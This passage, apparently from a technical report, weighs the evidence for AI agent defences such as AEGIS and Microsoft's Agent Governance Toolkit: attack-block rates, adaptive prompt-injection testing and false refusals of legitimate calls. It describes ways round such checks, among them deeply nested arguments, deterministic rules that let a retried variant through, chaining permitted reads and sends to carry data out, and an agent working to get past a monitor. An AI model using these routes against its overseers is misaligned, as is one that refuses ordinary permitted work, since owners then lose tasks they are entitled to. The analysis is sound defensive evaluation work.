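The usual evidence for a complete product is instead the share of attacks it stops. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a layer that intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run. The layer extracts all the text in a call's arguments, checks it against 22 patterns typical of attacks, and then applies a policy. In tests published in March, it blocked all 48 attacks in the researchers' own suite and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2 per cent).

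If the 48 attacks were a random sample of the attacks AEGIS will meet, statistics could limit how often it fails. Let p be the true share of attacks that get through. The chance of seeing no failures in 48 independent trials is (1 − p)⁴⁸. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/48) ≈ 0.06.

If more than about 6 per cent of attacks got through, a test of 48 attacks would end without a failure less than 5 per cent of the time. Even on the most favourable reading, the result is compatible with one attack in 17 succeeding. To bring that upper limit below 1 per cent, the researchers would have needed to test 299 attacks without a failure.

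However, Yuan and colleagues drew the attacks from techniques that OWASP and earlier research had documented, rather than sampling at random. Of the 48 attacks, 45 belong to categories that also appear in AEGIS's list of patterns, so the suite mostly shows that the patterns match what they were written to match. The other three attacks hid text deep inside nested arguments. AEGIS found the text at depths of 9 and 20. It could not read as far as depth 50, so it treated that call as suspicious, which makes the attack a useful test of failing closed.

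A real attacker can also search for a call that gets through and then reuse it, because AEGIS's patterns give the same answer to the same call every time. Suppose one in 1,000 variants of an attack succeeds. A suite of 48 random variants would miss it 95 per cent of the time, but an attacker who tried 3,000 would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding one that works. The 6 per cent limit applies to the average success rate across attacks, not to the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds.

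Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss new variants. They also exclude calls that bypass their software, which runs inside the agent's own program. The suite is also weak evidence for R1 because its path attacks rely on tricks such as steps up to a parent folder and unusual encodings. A plainly written path to a family photograph would apparently match none of the 22 patterns, so only a policy written for R1 would stop it.

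### The Agent Governance Toolkit's violation rate

Better-known figures for Microsoft's toolkit come from an internal test described in *Securing MCP*, the company's post about the protocol that many agents use to reach tools. The test used 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 valid. When the only protection was an instruction to the model to follow the rules, the violation rate was 26.67 per cent. The post describes this as more than one in four adversarial scenarios, which would be 12 of the 45, although 16 of all 60 prompts would give the same percentage.

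The post gives no rate for the toolkit itself. *Agent Governance Toolkit treats AI agent safety like infrastructure*, on maxrave.dev, traces the figure for prompts to the project's README, the introductory page of its code repository. *Microsoft AGT Proved Deterministic Enforcement. Where the Next Problem Starts*, by PolicyLayer, a company in the same field, says that the toolkit's rate in the same scenarios was 0 per cent, and that this should settle whether such enforcement is worthwhile.

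The comparison is good evidence that a model often breaks rules that exist only in its prompt. The toolkit's violation rate of zero is less informative. If a violation means that a forbidden call runs, and the toolkit refuses every call the policy forbids, the rate will be zero whenever the policy covers the scenarios and every call reaches the toolkit. Both conditions are in doubt in a real system, but a test is likely to satisfy them when the people who wrote it also control the policy and the set-up. The same limit applies to ConfGuard's perfect score on planted text, which its developers said followed from the design.

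The definition of a violation also leaves out some harm. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* says that the toolkit does not connect separate actions that are each allowed but together form an attack. If the policy lets an agent read a database and send messages, the agent could send out the database's contents and the toolkit would record no violation.

Even taken at face value, no failures in 45 random trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 6.4 per cent. The 15 valid prompts provide even weaker evidence about wrongful refusals. If the toolkit had accepted all of them, it might still refuse up to 18 per cent of such requests.

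### Adaptive testing

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works and changes the attack after each failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive tests on twelve recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). Using automated search and human attackers, they got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time. Dongol notes that most of the twelve were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

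Many of those defences tried to make a model recognise or resist malicious text, so their failure does not mean that R1 would fail. It does show that a low score on a fixed suite can be weak evidence that a defence works. Monitors outside the model have done better, but they too look weaker under adaptive attack. In a separate test, KAIROS let through a larger share of attacks when the attacker kept rewriting the planted text, and an early version of Tether often failed against an agent trying to get past it.

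In an adaptive test of R1, testers could try to delete any decoy photograph. The developers would give them the core's source code, its policy and the text of every refusal, because a determined attacker may obtain all three. The testers could run code under the agent's account and try as often as they liked within a fixed period. A missing photograph is easy to verify, so nobody would have to make a judgment call about whether an attack had succeeded.

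The report should state who the testers were and how much time, money and computing power they had. A failure to break the enforcement is much stronger evidence after three specialists have worked for a month than after one person has tried for an afternoon. AI agents can now do some of this work, as Chromium's guide for them suggests, which makes long searches cheaper for both developers and attackers. After repairing a flaw, the developers should test again with new attacks, since a repair that stops the old attack may not stop a close variant.

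### Counting refused work

A core that refuses every request would block all 48 of Yuan and colleagues' attacks, pass every adaptive test of R1 and satisfy Dongol's definition of security. Reports of attack results therefore need to include the share of ordinary work that the system completes, measured with the same version and policy. Otherwise, developers could test attacks under strict settings and ordinary work under relaxed ones, and report two good results that no single product achieves.

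A false-alarm rate of 1.2 per cent per call can disrupt a much larger share of tasks. If errors are independent, a task that needs 20 calls has a 1 − 0.988²⁰, or about 21 per cent, chance of at least one wrongful refusal. For a task with 50 calls, the chance is about 45 per cent.

In practice the errors would not be independent. All six of AEGIS's false alarms were legitimate database queries containing an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack. An analyst who queries databases all day might trigger this false alarm constantly, while someone who writes chapters and pays invoices might never trigger it, so the average over 500 mixed calls is a poor estimate for either person.

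The assistant's developers should therefore measure refusals on work like its owners' work, and count finished tasks as well as refused calls. A refusal may matter little if the agent finds another permitted way to do the job, or it may stop the job completely. For R1, they could collect a few hundred real requests to tidy, rename and delete drafts, run them with and without the rule, and examine each task that finished only without it. Some of those tasks will have needed a file outside the project folder, so R1 stopped them correctly. The rest will have failed because of faults in the core, which the owner would otherwise discover.
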